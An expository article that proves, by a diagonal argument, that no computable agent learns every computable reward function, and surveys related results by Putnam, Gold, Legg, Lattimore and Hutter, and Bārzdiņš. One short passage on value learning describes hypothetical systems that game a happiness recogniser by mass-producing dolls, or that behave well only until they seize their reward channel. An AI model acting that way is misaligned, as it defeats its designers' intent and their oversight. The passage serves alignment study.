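# Why no computable agent can learn every computable reward function

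## Agents, reward functions and what counts as learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent chooses actions, receives a numerical reward for each one and uses the rewards to choose better later. The rule that determines the rewards is the reward function. An agent typically learns one particular reward function, such as the score of a video game. No agent that is itself a computer program can learn every reward function that a computer program can work out. The short proof constructs, for any such agent, a reward function that always rewards the action the agent currently rates lower.

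Mathematicians call this kind of argument a diagonal argument. Diagonal arguments go back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets in the nineteenth century, and in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam began the study of what computable learners can predict. How much the argument proves about rewards depends on how one defines an agent, a reward function and, above all, learning.

### The basic setting

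An agent faces an infinite series of situations, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each, it chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, exactly one of which earns a reward of 1, while the other earns 0. A reward function can therefore be written as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s whose n-th entry is the rewarded action in situation n. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … rewards action 0 in odd-numbered situations and action 1 in even-numbered ones. The agent meets each situation once, in order, and its actions in one situation don't affect the rewards in any other. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) calls a model with this last property stateless.

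An agent is a rule that takes everything observed so far and returns its current estimate of the best next action. The agent need not take that action, because an exploring agent sometimes tries one it rates lower to see what reward follows.

After each step, an agent with full feedback sees the reward that every action would have given, while an agent with partial feedback sees only the reward for the action it took. Hartline uses the terms this way and calls problems with partial feedback by their usual name, multi-armed bandits, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead calls this kind of feedback "bandit feedback" and keeps "partial feedback" for cases between it and full feedback.

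When there are three or more actions, it matters a lot whether the agent sees the reward for every action or only for the one it chose, because a reward of 0 doesn't reveal which of the other actions would have been rewarded. In the basic setting there are only two actions and the agent knows that exactly one is rewarded, so it can work out the other action's reward from its own and never needs to explore. After n situations it knows the first n entries of the sequence for certain and only has to guess the next one.

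Predicting a sequence has its own literature, which treats the sequence as data and does not involve reward. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot calls this task extrapolation and distinguishes it from identification, where the learner must eventually name a program that generates the sequence. Learning a reward function here means extrapolation, so an agent that reliably picks the rewarded action has learned the function, whether or not it could write it down.

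### Computable reward functions, and how many there are

A reward function is computable if some program, given any number n, prints the rewarded action in situation n and then stops. "Program" here means, as in Alan Turing's 1936 definition, a finite table of commands for a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, with no limit on time or memory.

A total program answers on every input, while a partial one may run forever on some inputs. For example, a program that tries 0, 1, 2, … in turn until it finds a number whose square is the input prints 3 when given 9 but never stops when given 10. A program for a reward function has to be total, since every situation has a rewarded action. An agent may be total or partial. Belot lets a partial agent count as successful on a sequence if it fails to answer only finitely many times.

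There are only countably many computable reward functions, meaning that a single list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, can contain them all. Each one has a program, which is a finite text in a finite alphabet. All such texts can be listed from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length. Removing the texts that compute no reward function leaves a list that covers every computable reward function.

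No list has room for all reward functions, computable or not, and Cantor's argument shows why. Take any list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Build a new sequence by flipping the first entry of the first sequence, the second entry of the second, and so on down the list. The new sequence differs from the n-th one at place n, so it appears nowhere on the list. Reward functions as a whole are therefore uncountable, and all but countably many of them have no program at all. (Whether the learnable ones are also negligible in the sense of probability is a separate matter.)

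The same construction, applied to the list of computable reward functions, gives a flipped sequence that is not on the list and so cannot be computable. Computing it would mean finding the n-th program on the list, running it on n and flipping the answer. The first step fails because it requires striking out every text that doesn't compute a reward function. No program can determine, for every text, whether it computes a reward function or runs forever on some input, because such a program would make the flipped sequence computable. The list therefore exists, but no program can produce it. A list is called uniformly computable if one program computes the n-th value of the k-th function for all k and n. No uniformly computable list contains every computable reward function.

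Much of the later argument depends on this difference between a list that exists and a list that a program can print. Belot explains that learning would be easy for an agent with no computational limits. The agent would go down the list to the first reward function that agrees with everything observed so far and use it to make its estimate. Every mistake would rule out at least one candidate, so if the true reward function were at place k, the agent would make at most k − 1 mistakes. The evidence in the basic setting is good enough for this method, but a computable agent doesn't have the list.

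In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give what they call a philosophical reason for studying computable environments. They start from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable in the intuitive sense. Applied to physics, the thesis implies that the universe is computable, which makes computable environments the largest class of interest. A reader who doubts that the thesis extends to physics can still treat the computable reward functions as a natural test, since they include every reward function that anyone could program.

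### Strict and average learning

Let F(n) be the number of wrong estimates the agent makes in the first n situations. The agent learns a reward function strictly if it makes only finitely many wrong estimates, so that F(n) eventually stops growing. It learns the reward function on average if F(n)/n tends to zero, even if the errors never stop. Belot calls these "learning" and "weak learning" respectively.

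Strict learning implies average learning, but an example of his shows that the converse is false. In it, an agent always estimates 0, and the reward function rewards action 1 in situations 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and action 0 everywhere else. The agent is wrong 7 times in the first million situations and 10 times in the first billion. It learns on average because its error rate approaches zero, but not strictly, because it never stops making errors. An agent that is wrong at every perfect square makes far more errors, a thousand in the first million situations, and still learns on average. An agent that is wrong in every even-numbered situation has an error rate of one half and learns in neither sense.

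The agent in this example counts as learning even though it ignores its observations, because both definitions depend only on how well its estimates match the payoffs. For a single reward function, a lucky fixed guess is as good as any method. The definitions become interesting when the same agent must learn every reward function in a large set.

Neither definition sets a deadline. An agent that is wrong for the first trillion situations and right ever after has learned strictly, though it may never observe anything that shows it has made its last mistake. The lack of a deadline would seriously weaken a guarantee that some agent works, but it strengthens an impossibility result, because an agent that does not learn strictly even with unlimited time also fails any stricter standard that sets a deadline for the last mistake.

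### From estimates to the value of a policy

Lattimore and Hutter work in the much wider setting of general reinforcement learning. Their agent follows a policy, a rule that turns the history so far into an action. The environment takes the whole history and the latest action and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, so rewards may depend on everything the agent has done. In one of their environments, the action "up" always gives a reward of ½, while "down" gives 0 until the agent has chosen it many times in a row, and 1 from then on. An agent that looked only at the next reward would never discover the higher reward.

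Because an action can pay off late, they judge a policy by its value, a weighted average of all the rewards still to come. With weights γ(1), γ(2), … that have a finite sum, the value at step t is

[γ(t)·r(t) + γ(t+1)·r(t+1) + …] / [γ(t) + γ(t+1) + …],

where r(k) is the reward at step k. The division keeps values between 0 and 1 and makes early and late steps comparable. At each step there is some gap between the policy's value and the best value that any policy could still achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them, this gap tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows. A weakly optimal policy can go on making bad mistakes forever, as Lattimore and Hutter note, so long as they take up a vanishing fraction of the time.

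The strong and weak standards resemble strict and average learning, and in the basic setting they can match exactly. Suppose the agent always acts on its estimate and the weights shrink geometrically, with γ(k) = g^k for some g between 0 and 1. A wrong action then creates a gap of at least 1 − g at that step. Infinitely many errors therefore keep the gap from tending to zero, and the policy meets the strong standard exactly when the agent learns strictly. For the weak standard, the gaps over the first n steps sum to within g/(1 − g) of F(n), so the average gap tends to zero exactly when F(n)/n does.

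The match does not hold for all weights. Lattimore and Hutter also consider γ(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), under which the agent looks further ahead over time. The payoff at step t then has only 1/(t+1) of the total weight from that step onward, so a single error matters less the later it occurs. The agent that errs in situations 1, 10, 100 and so on has a gap of roughly 1/t at most. It therefore meets the strong standard on that reward function, even though it never stops making errors.

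The value standard is also lenient about irreversible mistakes. Suppose a policy leads the agent into what Lattimore and Hutter call a "hell" state, where rewards are extremely bad and escape is impossible. From then on, even the best possible policy does no better, so the gap is zero and the policy counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. The basic setting has no such traps, because every situation arrives regardless of what the agent did before, so one disastrous early choice cannot explain an agent's failure there.

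If policies or environments involve chance, the definition must also specify the sense in which the gap tends to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) lists four versions of asymptotic optimality. The strong and weak versions must hold with probability one. The other two require convergence in mean and convergence in probability, respectively, and are equivalent because values are bounded.

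### Two tasks called learning

An agent in such an environment may not know its reward function, how the environment works, or both. A delivery robot with orders to bring parcels to room 12 of an unmapped building knows its reward function but must learn the corridors. A kitchen robot with a perfect model of the kitchen may still have to learn what its owner likes to eat. People describe both robots as learning. In general reinforcement learning, as Leike describes it, the agent starts without knowing either the structure of the environment or the goal. In planning, the agent has the true environment from the start and only has to find a good policy.

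The basic setting poses the first problem, since the sequence that the agent must learn is the reward function. The same mathematics would also describe the second problem. Suppose the agent knows that a green light gives a reward of 1, and the unknown sequence determines which of two buttons turns the light green. The two problems differ in practice because an agent can learn what buttons do by pressing them, but information about what people want has to come from people.

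Value learning means designing an AI system to find out from evidence what people want, instead of giving it a finished objective. It is an instance of the first task, and people attempt it because nobody knows how to write the objective down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses an early proposal to train a system to recognise signs of human happiness and then have it bring about as many of them as possible. The easiest way to do so would be to mass-produce small animated dolls that trigger the recogniser. A better model of the world would only help the system make the dolls more efficiently. The forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited computing power and data, but still treats the choice of a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) as an unsolved problem. It considers learning one from human behaviour. Recent formal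 work such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has the same structure. The true reward function expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and the agent, which does not know it, pursues an approximation that may come from data on human choices.

The evidence in value learning is usually poorer than in the basic setting. In inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known technical version, the system watches an expert act and tries to recover the reward function behind the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that this problem is underspecified, because the behaviour alone does not determine which reward function produced it. People could instead send the system a reward after each action, but Soares objects that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it gained control of the reward channel. An agent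 in the basic setting faces neither difficulty, because after every step it knows for certain which action was right.

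## A reward function built to contradict the agent's estimate

Even with evidence this good, any agent A that is a total program (one that returns an estimate for every possible list of observations) is wrong in every estimate it makes for some reward function. A short procedure converts A's program into a program for that reward function.

### The construction

Begin before the first situation, when there is nothing to observe yet. Run A on the empty list, read its estimate, and let the other action pay in situation 1. There is now one observation. Run A on it, read the new estimate, and let the other action pay in situation 2. Continue in the same way forever. If b(n) stands for the action that pays in situation n, and A(…) for the agent's estimate after the observations in the brackets, the recipe is

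b(n) = 1 − A(b(1), …, b(n−1)).

Subtracting from 1 swaps the two actions. The formula is not circular, because each entry depends only on earlier ones and the first depends only on A. The result is the diagonal reward function of A, which applies the flip from Cantor's argument to the successive estimates of a single agent.

The reward function b is computable. To find b(n), a program computes b(1) through b(n) in order, running A once for each entry. It can do this because A is itself a program, so it can be used as a subroutine, and because A is total, so each of the n runs halts. If one of the runs never halted, the program for b would get stuck, which is why the general theorem has to treat partial agents separately.

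A is also wrong at every step. When A meets b, its observations before situation n are b(1), …, b(n−1), the same list the recipe fed it. The same program with the same input gives the same output, so A's estimate is 1 − b(n), the action that does not pay. The number of wrong estimates F(n) therefore equals n, the error rate stays at 1, and A learns b neither strictly nor on average. In each situation, one of the two actions pays, so either "always 0" or "always 1" would earn at least n/2 over n situations and do better than A while ignoring the evidence.

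### Two worked examples

Consider a majority agent, which picks the action that has paid more often so far and settles ties in favour of action 0. The recipe gives this reward function:

| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action that pays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

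Each time action 1 is the rewarded action, its count moves ahead of action 0's. The agent then switches to action 1, action 0 is rewarded, and the two counts are equal again. If the agent acts on its estimates, it scores 0 over ten situations, while "always 0" and "always 1" would each have scored 5.

Anyone looking at the bottom row can see what the agent is missing, and the obvious repair is to let it notice the alternation. Suppose an alternation agent looks at the last four situations. If the paying action switched every time, the agent estimates that it will switch again, and otherwise it follows the majority rule. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … this agent makes four mistakes and then no more, so it strictly learns the reward function that defeats the majority agent. But it has a diagonal reward function of its own:

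| Situation | Times 0 has paid | Times 1 has paid | Rule in use | Estimate | Action that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | majority | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | majority | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | alternation | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | majority | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | majority | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | tie | 0 | 1 |
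| 10 | 4 | 5 | majority | 1 | 0 |

The two reward functions first differ in situation 5. By then the alternation agent has seen 1, 0, 1, 0 and expects 1 next, so the reward function built against it rewards action 0. An agent that notices the pattern is a different program, so the construction produces a different sequence for it.

The new sequence is also simple. After situation 10 the counts are equal and the last four entries are 1, 0, 1, 0, as they were after situation 4. The agent's estimate depends on nothing else, so the six entries from situations 5 to 10 (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0) repeat forever. A programmer could add a rule that detects cycles of length six, but the modified agent would also have its own diagonal reward function.

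### The table is fixed in advance

If an agent is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same estimate after the same observations, the rewards that contradict its estimates can be worked out before it runs. Anyone who has the agent's program can compute the first million entries of b and store them in a table. When the agent is later run against that table, its first million estimates will all be wrong, even though nobody changes the rewards in response to them.

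The table need not mention the agent. "Action 1 pays in odd-numbered situations" is a complete description of the majority agent's diagonal reward function, and somebody who had never heard of that agent might choose it for quite different reasons. (Agents that toss coins need a modified construction, because nobody can print their estimates beforehand.)

An agent cannot protect itself from the diagonal argument by monitoring its own performance. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) considers prediction methods that check their performance now and then and add new hypotheses when the old ones do badly. Such a method is more complicated, but it is still one fixed method that determines in advance what to predict after every possible sequence of data, so the diagonal argument applies to all of it, including the self-checks.

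Adding a self-check to an agent can make it worse. Suppose the majority agent gets an extra rule that reverses its next estimate if its last ten were all wrong. The first ten entries of its diagonal reward function stay the same. From situation 11 the extra rule always applies, because the agent has never been right. In situation 11 the counts are tied at five each, so the majority rule gives 0, the extra rule reverses this to 1, and the reward function rewards action 0. Action 0 is now ahead, so the same thing happens in every later situation, and the full sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, … The agent is wrong forever, even though this reward function is constant from situation 11 onwards and the majority rule alone would have estimated it correctly from there.

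### Why exploring does not help

On the diagonal reward function the action the agent rates lower is always the one that pays, so exploring looks like a way out.

Suppose the majority agent takes its lower-rated action in every tenth situation. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, each of these trials earns 1, so after a hundred situations the agent has scored 10 instead of 0. Taking the same action every time would have scored 50. Exploring reveals nothing new in the basic setting, so the counts are the same as before and all hundred estimates are still wrong.

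An agent could even explore in every situation and always do the opposite of what it judges best. It would collect the full reward from b while misjudging every situation. This is a good reason to define learning by the agent's estimates rather than its score. If the designer then reversed the estimates themselves, the result would be a new agent with a new diagonal reward function.

The reward function can also be built to contradict the agent's action instead of its estimate. Let the rewarded action b(n) be whichever action the agent will not take in situation n. As long as the agent explores on a computable schedule, its actions are as predictable as its estimates, so the construction still works. The agent now earns nothing, whether or not it explores. If it explores in every tenth situation, its estimate is right in exactly those situations, but exploring makes it act against that estimate.

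### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Lattimore and Hutter aim at the action, since a policy in their setting returns an action and no separate estimate. Part 2 of their Theorem 8 states that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments. For the proof they take an arbitrary computable policy π with two actions, "up" and "down", and build an environment whose reward at each step is

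- 1 if the action differs from π(history),
- 0 if it is the same.

The environment is computable because π is. After any history, a policy that always takes the action π would not take earns 1 at every remaining step, so the optimal value is 1. The policy π earns 0 at every step, so its value is 0. The gap is always 1, and so is its average over time, so π fails the weak standard, which requires that average to tend to zero. This holds for any weights γ, because a weighted average of ones is 1 and a weighted average of zeros is 0.

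These rewards may depend on the agent's earlier actions, which the basic setting rules out. For example, suppose π starts with "up" and then always repeats its previous action. The environment built from it rewards "down" at the first step and every change of action after that. The rewarded action at step 2 depends on the action taken at step 1, so no single sequence of 0s and 1s can describe the environment. The rule is still fixed, and a table with one row for every possible history could specify it in advance. The policy π chooses "up" forever and receives no reward, while a policy that alternates, starting with "down", receives 1 at every step.

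The environment has no trap of the kind that makes the value standard lenient. However long π has been earning 0, another policy could take over and earn 1 at every step from then on.

Lattimore and Hutter write that this part of their theorem has "no real new ideas" and trace the technique to Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which is about predicting binary sequences. Legg's predictor p is a total program that reads the sequence so far and outputs a guess at the next symbol. To defeat it, he sets x₁ = 1 − p(λ), where λ is the empty string, then x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on. This is the formula for b in different notation. His standard of success is also the same as strict learning, and he relates it to earlier work by Barzdin and Gold. Legg's main results, which concern how complex a powerful predictor has to be, build on this construction.

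### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Hilary Putnam had used the argument decades earlier against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Carnap wanted to define a function that measures how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. If every raven seen so far has had two wings, for example, the function should measure how strongly this supports the claim that the next raven will have two wings. Putnam's essay appeared in a 1963 volume on Carnap, but Sterkenburg notes that Putnam wrote it in the mid-1950s.

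A confirmation function can be used to predict the colour of the next object in a numbered row, where each object is either red or not. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam set two conditions for such a function. The learning condition is that, if the colours follow any computable pattern, the function must from some point on give the next colour in the pattern a probability above one half. The computability condition is only that, at any point in the row, it must be possible to compute how many red objects in succession would raise the probability of another red one above one half. Putnam proved that no function meets both conditions.

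Because the function is computable, we can construct a computable pattern that it never predicts reliably. The objects are red until the function gives red a probability above one half. The next object is then another colour, and the process repeats. The colour the function rates most probable is therefore wrong at every break, though it may well be right between breaks. Translated to rewards, this version of the argument rules out strict learning but does not rule out average learning.

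Later authors usually assume outright that the function is computable, which lets them construct a row of objects on which it fails at every place. For each object, they compute the probability that it is red, given the colours so far. If the probability is above one half, they make the object some other colour, and if not, they make it red. The colour that occurs therefore never has a probability above one half. Sterkenburg (2026) proves this version in a few lines in *Solomonoff Induction* and remarks that Putnam's original proof, based on Gödel's, was more involved.

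The argument also applies to a weaker learning condition. Sterkenburg points out that one may require a method to detect every computable pattern, or only every pattern that some available method could detect. The weaker requirement sounds more reasonable because it doesn't fault a method for missing what every method misses. A still fails it, because an agent that always returns the opposite of A's estimate is just as computable as A and is right every time on A's diagonal reward function.

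In a radio talk, Putnam himself applied the proof to machines, calling it an argument that no "cleverest possible" learning machine can exist.

Carnap accepted that the two conditions conflict and chose to give up the learning condition. He and Putnam disagreed about Putnam's example of a law that the objects at prime-numbered places are red. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it. He would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the colour at one place depends on a fixed number of places just before it, and never on the place's own number. The corresponding reward function rewards action 1 in prime-numbered situations and action 0 in all others. It is easy to compute, so an agent that is supposed to learn every computable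 reward function has to learn this one, whatever physicists would say about it.

Putnam believed that a different method could satisfy both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method always uses the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anybody proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually adopt it and keep it. The same procedure makes learning easy for an agent with a complete list of the computable reward functions, and it has the same weakness there. Sterkenburg, building on a 1994 critique by Kelly and colleagues, argues that the method depends on a stream of hypotheses from outside. If a program supplies the stream, the program and the method together form one computable agent, so the diagonal argument applies to it, and no program can supply a stream that contains every computable hypothesis.

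Putnam knew this, and wrote that if a method's next prediction depends only on past observations, then either the prediction is not computable in practice or "some law will elude the method altogether". He thought that science avoids this limit because its predictions also depend on which theories people propose. Sterkenburg accepts the impossibility proof but rejects the contrast with Carnap's functions, which could also use hypotheses supplied from outside. So either science is bound to miss some computable patterns, or scientists come up with hypotheses by a process that is not computable.

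### The argument in writing on AI alignment

An explicit version about learning reward functions appears in a blog post, *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026). For an agent π, the post defines a reward function R_π that gives 0 whenever π takes the action it currently estimates to be optimal, and 1 otherwise. It concludes that no computable agent can learn every computable reward function. (It also asserts that the learnable ones have "measure zero", a separate claim that has no definite meaning until somebody names a probability distribution.)

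The post's conclusion about computable agents is right, but its explanation is misleading. In the basic setting, a deterministic agent's actions don't change R_π, so there is no loop. The post says that learning R_π would mean always taking the non-optimal action, "which changes what R_π rewards", so that "the loop never converges". But the alternation agent's reward function is 1, 0, 1, 0 followed by 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 over and over, whatever the agent does. The agent fails because its program doesn't fit this sequence.

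The post also treats a reward function as assigning one reward to each pair of state and action. This conflicts with R_π if states recur, because the agent may change its estimate between visits to a state, and R_π would then have to give a different reward for the same action there. If the reward were the same on every visit and there were only finitely many states, an agent that tried every action in each state could memorise the rewards. The construction needs either a new situation at every step, as in the basic setting, or rewards that may depend on the history, as in Lattimore and Hutter's environment.

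Given either of these, the result for reward functions follows from known theorems. Legg's lemma becomes the statement about the basic setting if we read its symbols as the rewarded actions. Lattimore and Hutter already write in terms of rewards. Their theorem is stated for agents that do not know their environment, but the environment in the proof produces no observations except rewards, so the agent has only the reward rule to learn.

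## Why no computable agent learns every computable reward function

For every total computable agent, there is a computable reward function on which all of the agent's estimates are wrong. The diagonal construction proves this theorem, which rules out both strict and average learning.

### The order of the quantifiers

By the theorem, each computable agent fails to learn some computable reward function, which may differ from agent to agent. There is no single computable reward function that every computable agent fails to learn. For any computable reward function r, we can write an agent that ignores its observations and returns r(n) in situation n. This agent is computable because r is, and it never makes a mistake on r.

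Its programmer must already have known r, but the agent shows that any single computable reward function can be learned by some computable agent. Similarly, for any finite set of these functions, one agent can learn them all. For example, an agent that works through a list of a thousand reward functions, moving to the next one after each mistake, makes at most 999 mistakes. Learning becomes impossible only when one agent must learn infinitely many reward functions, and even then only for some infinite sets.

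### Repairing the agent

Suppose a designer wants to fix agent A's failure on its diagonal reward function. The simplest fix is an agent B that simulates A and returns the opposite estimate. B is always right on that reward function, but it has its own diagonal reward function, which always returns the opposite of B's estimate. That opposite is A's estimate, so A is always right on the reward function that B always gets wrong.

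Let A be the majority agent from the worked example, so B picks the action that has been rewarded less often, or action 1 when the counts are tied. B's diagonal reward function is 0, 0, 0, …, one of the easiest to learn. The designer could combine the two in an agent C that follows A until its first mistake and B from then on. C makes at most one mistake on each of the diagonal reward functions for A and B. But it is always wrong on 1, 1, 1, …, because A's first estimate is 0 and B then keeps choosing action 0, which has never been rewarded.

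| Agent | Mistakes on 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Mistakes on 0, 0, 0, … | Mistakes on 1, 1, 1, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority) | every situation | none | 1 |
| B (opposite of A) | none | every situation | every situation except the first |
| C (A until its first mistake, then B) | 1 | none | every situation |

Some further agent learns all three of these reward functions and fails on yet another, so the repairs lead to an endless regress.

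### When the agent has to name a program

Under the definitions of learning used so far, the agent only has to give its next estimate. In the 1960s E. Mark Gold studied learners that must also name a program after each observation, as their current conjecture about the whole reward function. Such an agent succeeds only if it changes its conjecture finitely often and its final program computes the reward function. Gold called this identification in the limit. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, summarises two of Gold's main results. If a program can list a class of total computable functions, some machine identifies every member of the class. No machine identifies every total computable function.

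Suppose, for contradiction, that an agent M identifies every computable reward function. Then every finite list σ of observations has a continuation that makes M change its conjecture. To see this, consider σ followed by 0s forever and σ followed by 1s forever. These are two different computable reward functions, so M must end up with a correct program for each, and no program computes both. On at least one of them, M must therefore abandon the conjecture it held after σ, and it does so after finitely many more observations.

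A program can find such a continuation by running M on every possible continuation, shortest first, until M's conjecture changes. Every run of M halts, because any finite list of observations is the beginning of some computable reward function, and M must output a program at every stage of learning that function. The searching program appends the continuation it finds and repeats the search from the longer list, forever. The resulting infinite list defines a computable reward function on which M changes its conjecture infinitely often, so M does not identify it.

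This proof is less constructive than the diagonal one. Its search is guaranteed to succeed only if we assume that M identifies every computable reward function. With a real agent, the search may get stuck at some σ because no continuation of σ changes the agent's conjecture. The agent then names the same program for every reward function that begins with σ, so it is right about at most one of them. The agent fails whether or not the search gets stuck, but on different reward functions, and we may not be able to tell from its code which case holds.

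Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in their survey *Learning Recursive Functions*, prove that no program can convert every agent of Gold's kind into a computable reward function that the agent fails to identify. If such a program existed, the reward functions it produced would form a uniformly computable list. By Gold's positive result, some agent would identify every function on that list, including the one the program produced to defeat that agent.

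Under Gold's standard, an agent fails if it switches forever between different programs, even if they all compute the right reward function. Zeugmann and Zilles also prove a result of the Latvian mathematician Jānis Bārzdiņš, which implies that no computable agent learns every computable reward function even if such switches are allowed. In the basic setting, the proof builds a reward function in stages. During each stage, the reward function continues with 0s. For each longer list of observations, a search runs the program that the agent names after that list, to see whether it returns a value for the next situation. As soon as one of these programs does, the reward function rewards the other action in that situation, and a new stage begins.

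If every stage ends, the agent names infinitely many wrong programs. If one stage never ends, the agent fails on the reward function that continues with 0s forever, because none of the programs it names from then on returns a value for the next situation.

Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks show in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* that, for total agents, naming a program is no harder than estimating the next reward. They take a total agent that estimates rewards and write a program that contains the observations so far, then continues the sequence with whatever reward that agent would estimate next. A second agent that names this program needs a new one only when the first agent makes a mistake. If a total agent strictly learned every computable reward function, a second agent would therefore identify them all, which Gold's theorem rules out.

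### Learning by enumeration

Gold's positive result uses learning by enumeration, in which the agent goes down a list of reward functions and picks the first one that agrees with all observations. A computable agent can do this whenever the list is uniformly computable. Zeugmann and Zilles point out that one such list contains all the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Putnam's law about prime-numbered places is in this class, since a program can test whether a number is prime by trying divisors one by one.

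This method can make up to 999,999 mistakes if the true reward function is the millionth on the list. A weighted vote greatly lowers that limit. The agent gives the k-th reward function a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), so that the weights sum to 1. In each situation, it chooses the action with more weight behind it, counting only reward functions that its observations have not ruled out. Every mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true reward function is never ruled out, so its weight w is at most 1/2^m after m mistakes, and m is therefore at most log₂(1/w). For the millionth reward function, the limit is 39 mistakes.

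Freivalds and colleagues use weights that fall off more slowly, which lowers the bound to log₂ k plus much smaller terms. They also account for the fact that a program can only approximate an infinite sum of weights. The bound can't be improved much, because they construct a list on which every agent makes more than log₂ n − 3 mistakes on at least one of the first n reward functions.

Voting reduces the number of mistakes, but it also needs a uniformly computable list, and no such list contains every computable reward function. A computer can easily list all programs, but some of them run forever on some inputs, which causes a problem that Zeugmann and Zilles describe. Suppose the agent has found a program that agrees with its observations so far, but the program has not yet produced an output for a new situation. The agent may wait forever for that output, but if it moves on, it may discard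 the right program merely because it was slow.

No computable agent can always distinguish these cases, because the halting problem is undecidable, which means no program can determine for every program and input whether the program will halt on that input. A limit on running time would avoid this problem, but it would exclude every reward function that takes longer than the limit to compute.

### What a total agent can learn strictly

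Bārzdiņš proved in 1972 that no total agent can learn a set of reward functions that enumeration cannot. A total agent can strictly learn every reward function in a set if and only if the set lies inside a uniformly computable list.

Belot's short proof starts with a total agent A. For each finite list σ of observations, there is a reward function that begins with σ and from then on always rewards the action that A estimates. One program computes all of these reward functions, because it can go through the finite lists in order and A always produces an estimate. If A strictly learns some reward function r, then after A's last mistake, r always rewards the action that A estimates. So r is one of these reward functions, with σ running up to and including the last mistake.

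This list is simple for the majority agent. After any σ, the agent makes an estimate and picks an action, which then pays. That action's lead grows, so the agent keeps picking it forever. The majority agent therefore strictly learns exactly the reward functions that are constant from some point on. For example, it learns 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, … after a few mistakes, but it never learns the alternating sequence.

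The converse starts from a uniformly computable list. Learning by enumeration nearly works, but if the agent's observations agree with nothing on the list, its search never ends. Belot prevents this by interleaving the list with a second one, which contains every finite string of 0s and 1s followed by 0s forever. Whatever the agent observes, some entry then agrees with it. The agent always answers, so it is total, and it strictly learns everything on the original list.

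Belot also proves the related folklore result that every total agent returns exactly the same estimates as some learner by enumeration. The choice of list therefore determines a total agent's estimates, however sophisticated its program is.

Bārzdiņš's theorem makes precise why repairing an agent never lets it learn every computable reward function. If two total agents each strictly learn the reward functions on its own list, a designer can interleave the lists and obtain a total agent that learns everything on both. The designer can also merge infinitely many lists this way if one program computes them all. But each merged list is also uniformly computable, so it leaves out some computable reward function.

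Two agents of Gold's kind can't always be merged into one that learns everything either of them learns. Zeugmann and Zilles describe two sets of functions, each of which some agent can identify, although no single agent can identify all the functions in the two sets combined. One set contains the functions that are 0 from some point on, and the other contains the functions whose first value is the number of a program that computes the whole function. They illustrate the problem with a robot that has to explore a planet and learn its dynamics. If no single robot can learn under every model of the planet, one can send several different robots and hope that one of them succeeds.

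### Agents that may never answer

The diagonal construction works only for an agent that always answers. Without this premise, half of the theorem fails, because a single partial agent, one that may not always answer, learns every computable reward function on average. Podnieks showed this in *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 2* (1975), and Belot explains how the agent works.

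All programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. After n observations, Podnieks's agent P runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n, a few steps of each in turn, until one reproduces all n observations and also returns a value for situation n + 1. P returns that value as its estimate. If none of them does, P runs forever.

Suppose program N computes the true reward function. Once P has 2^N observations, program N is among those it runs, so from then on P always answers. Some answers may still be wrong, but a program that led to a wrong answer disagrees with the next observation, and P never uses it again. P runs only about log₂ n programs in the first n situations, so it gives at most about log₂ n wrong answers, which is about 20 in the first million situations and 30 in the first billion. It may also give no answer in up to 2^N situations at the start. P therefore fails at most about 2^N +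 log₂ n times in total, and this number divided by n tends to zero as n grows.

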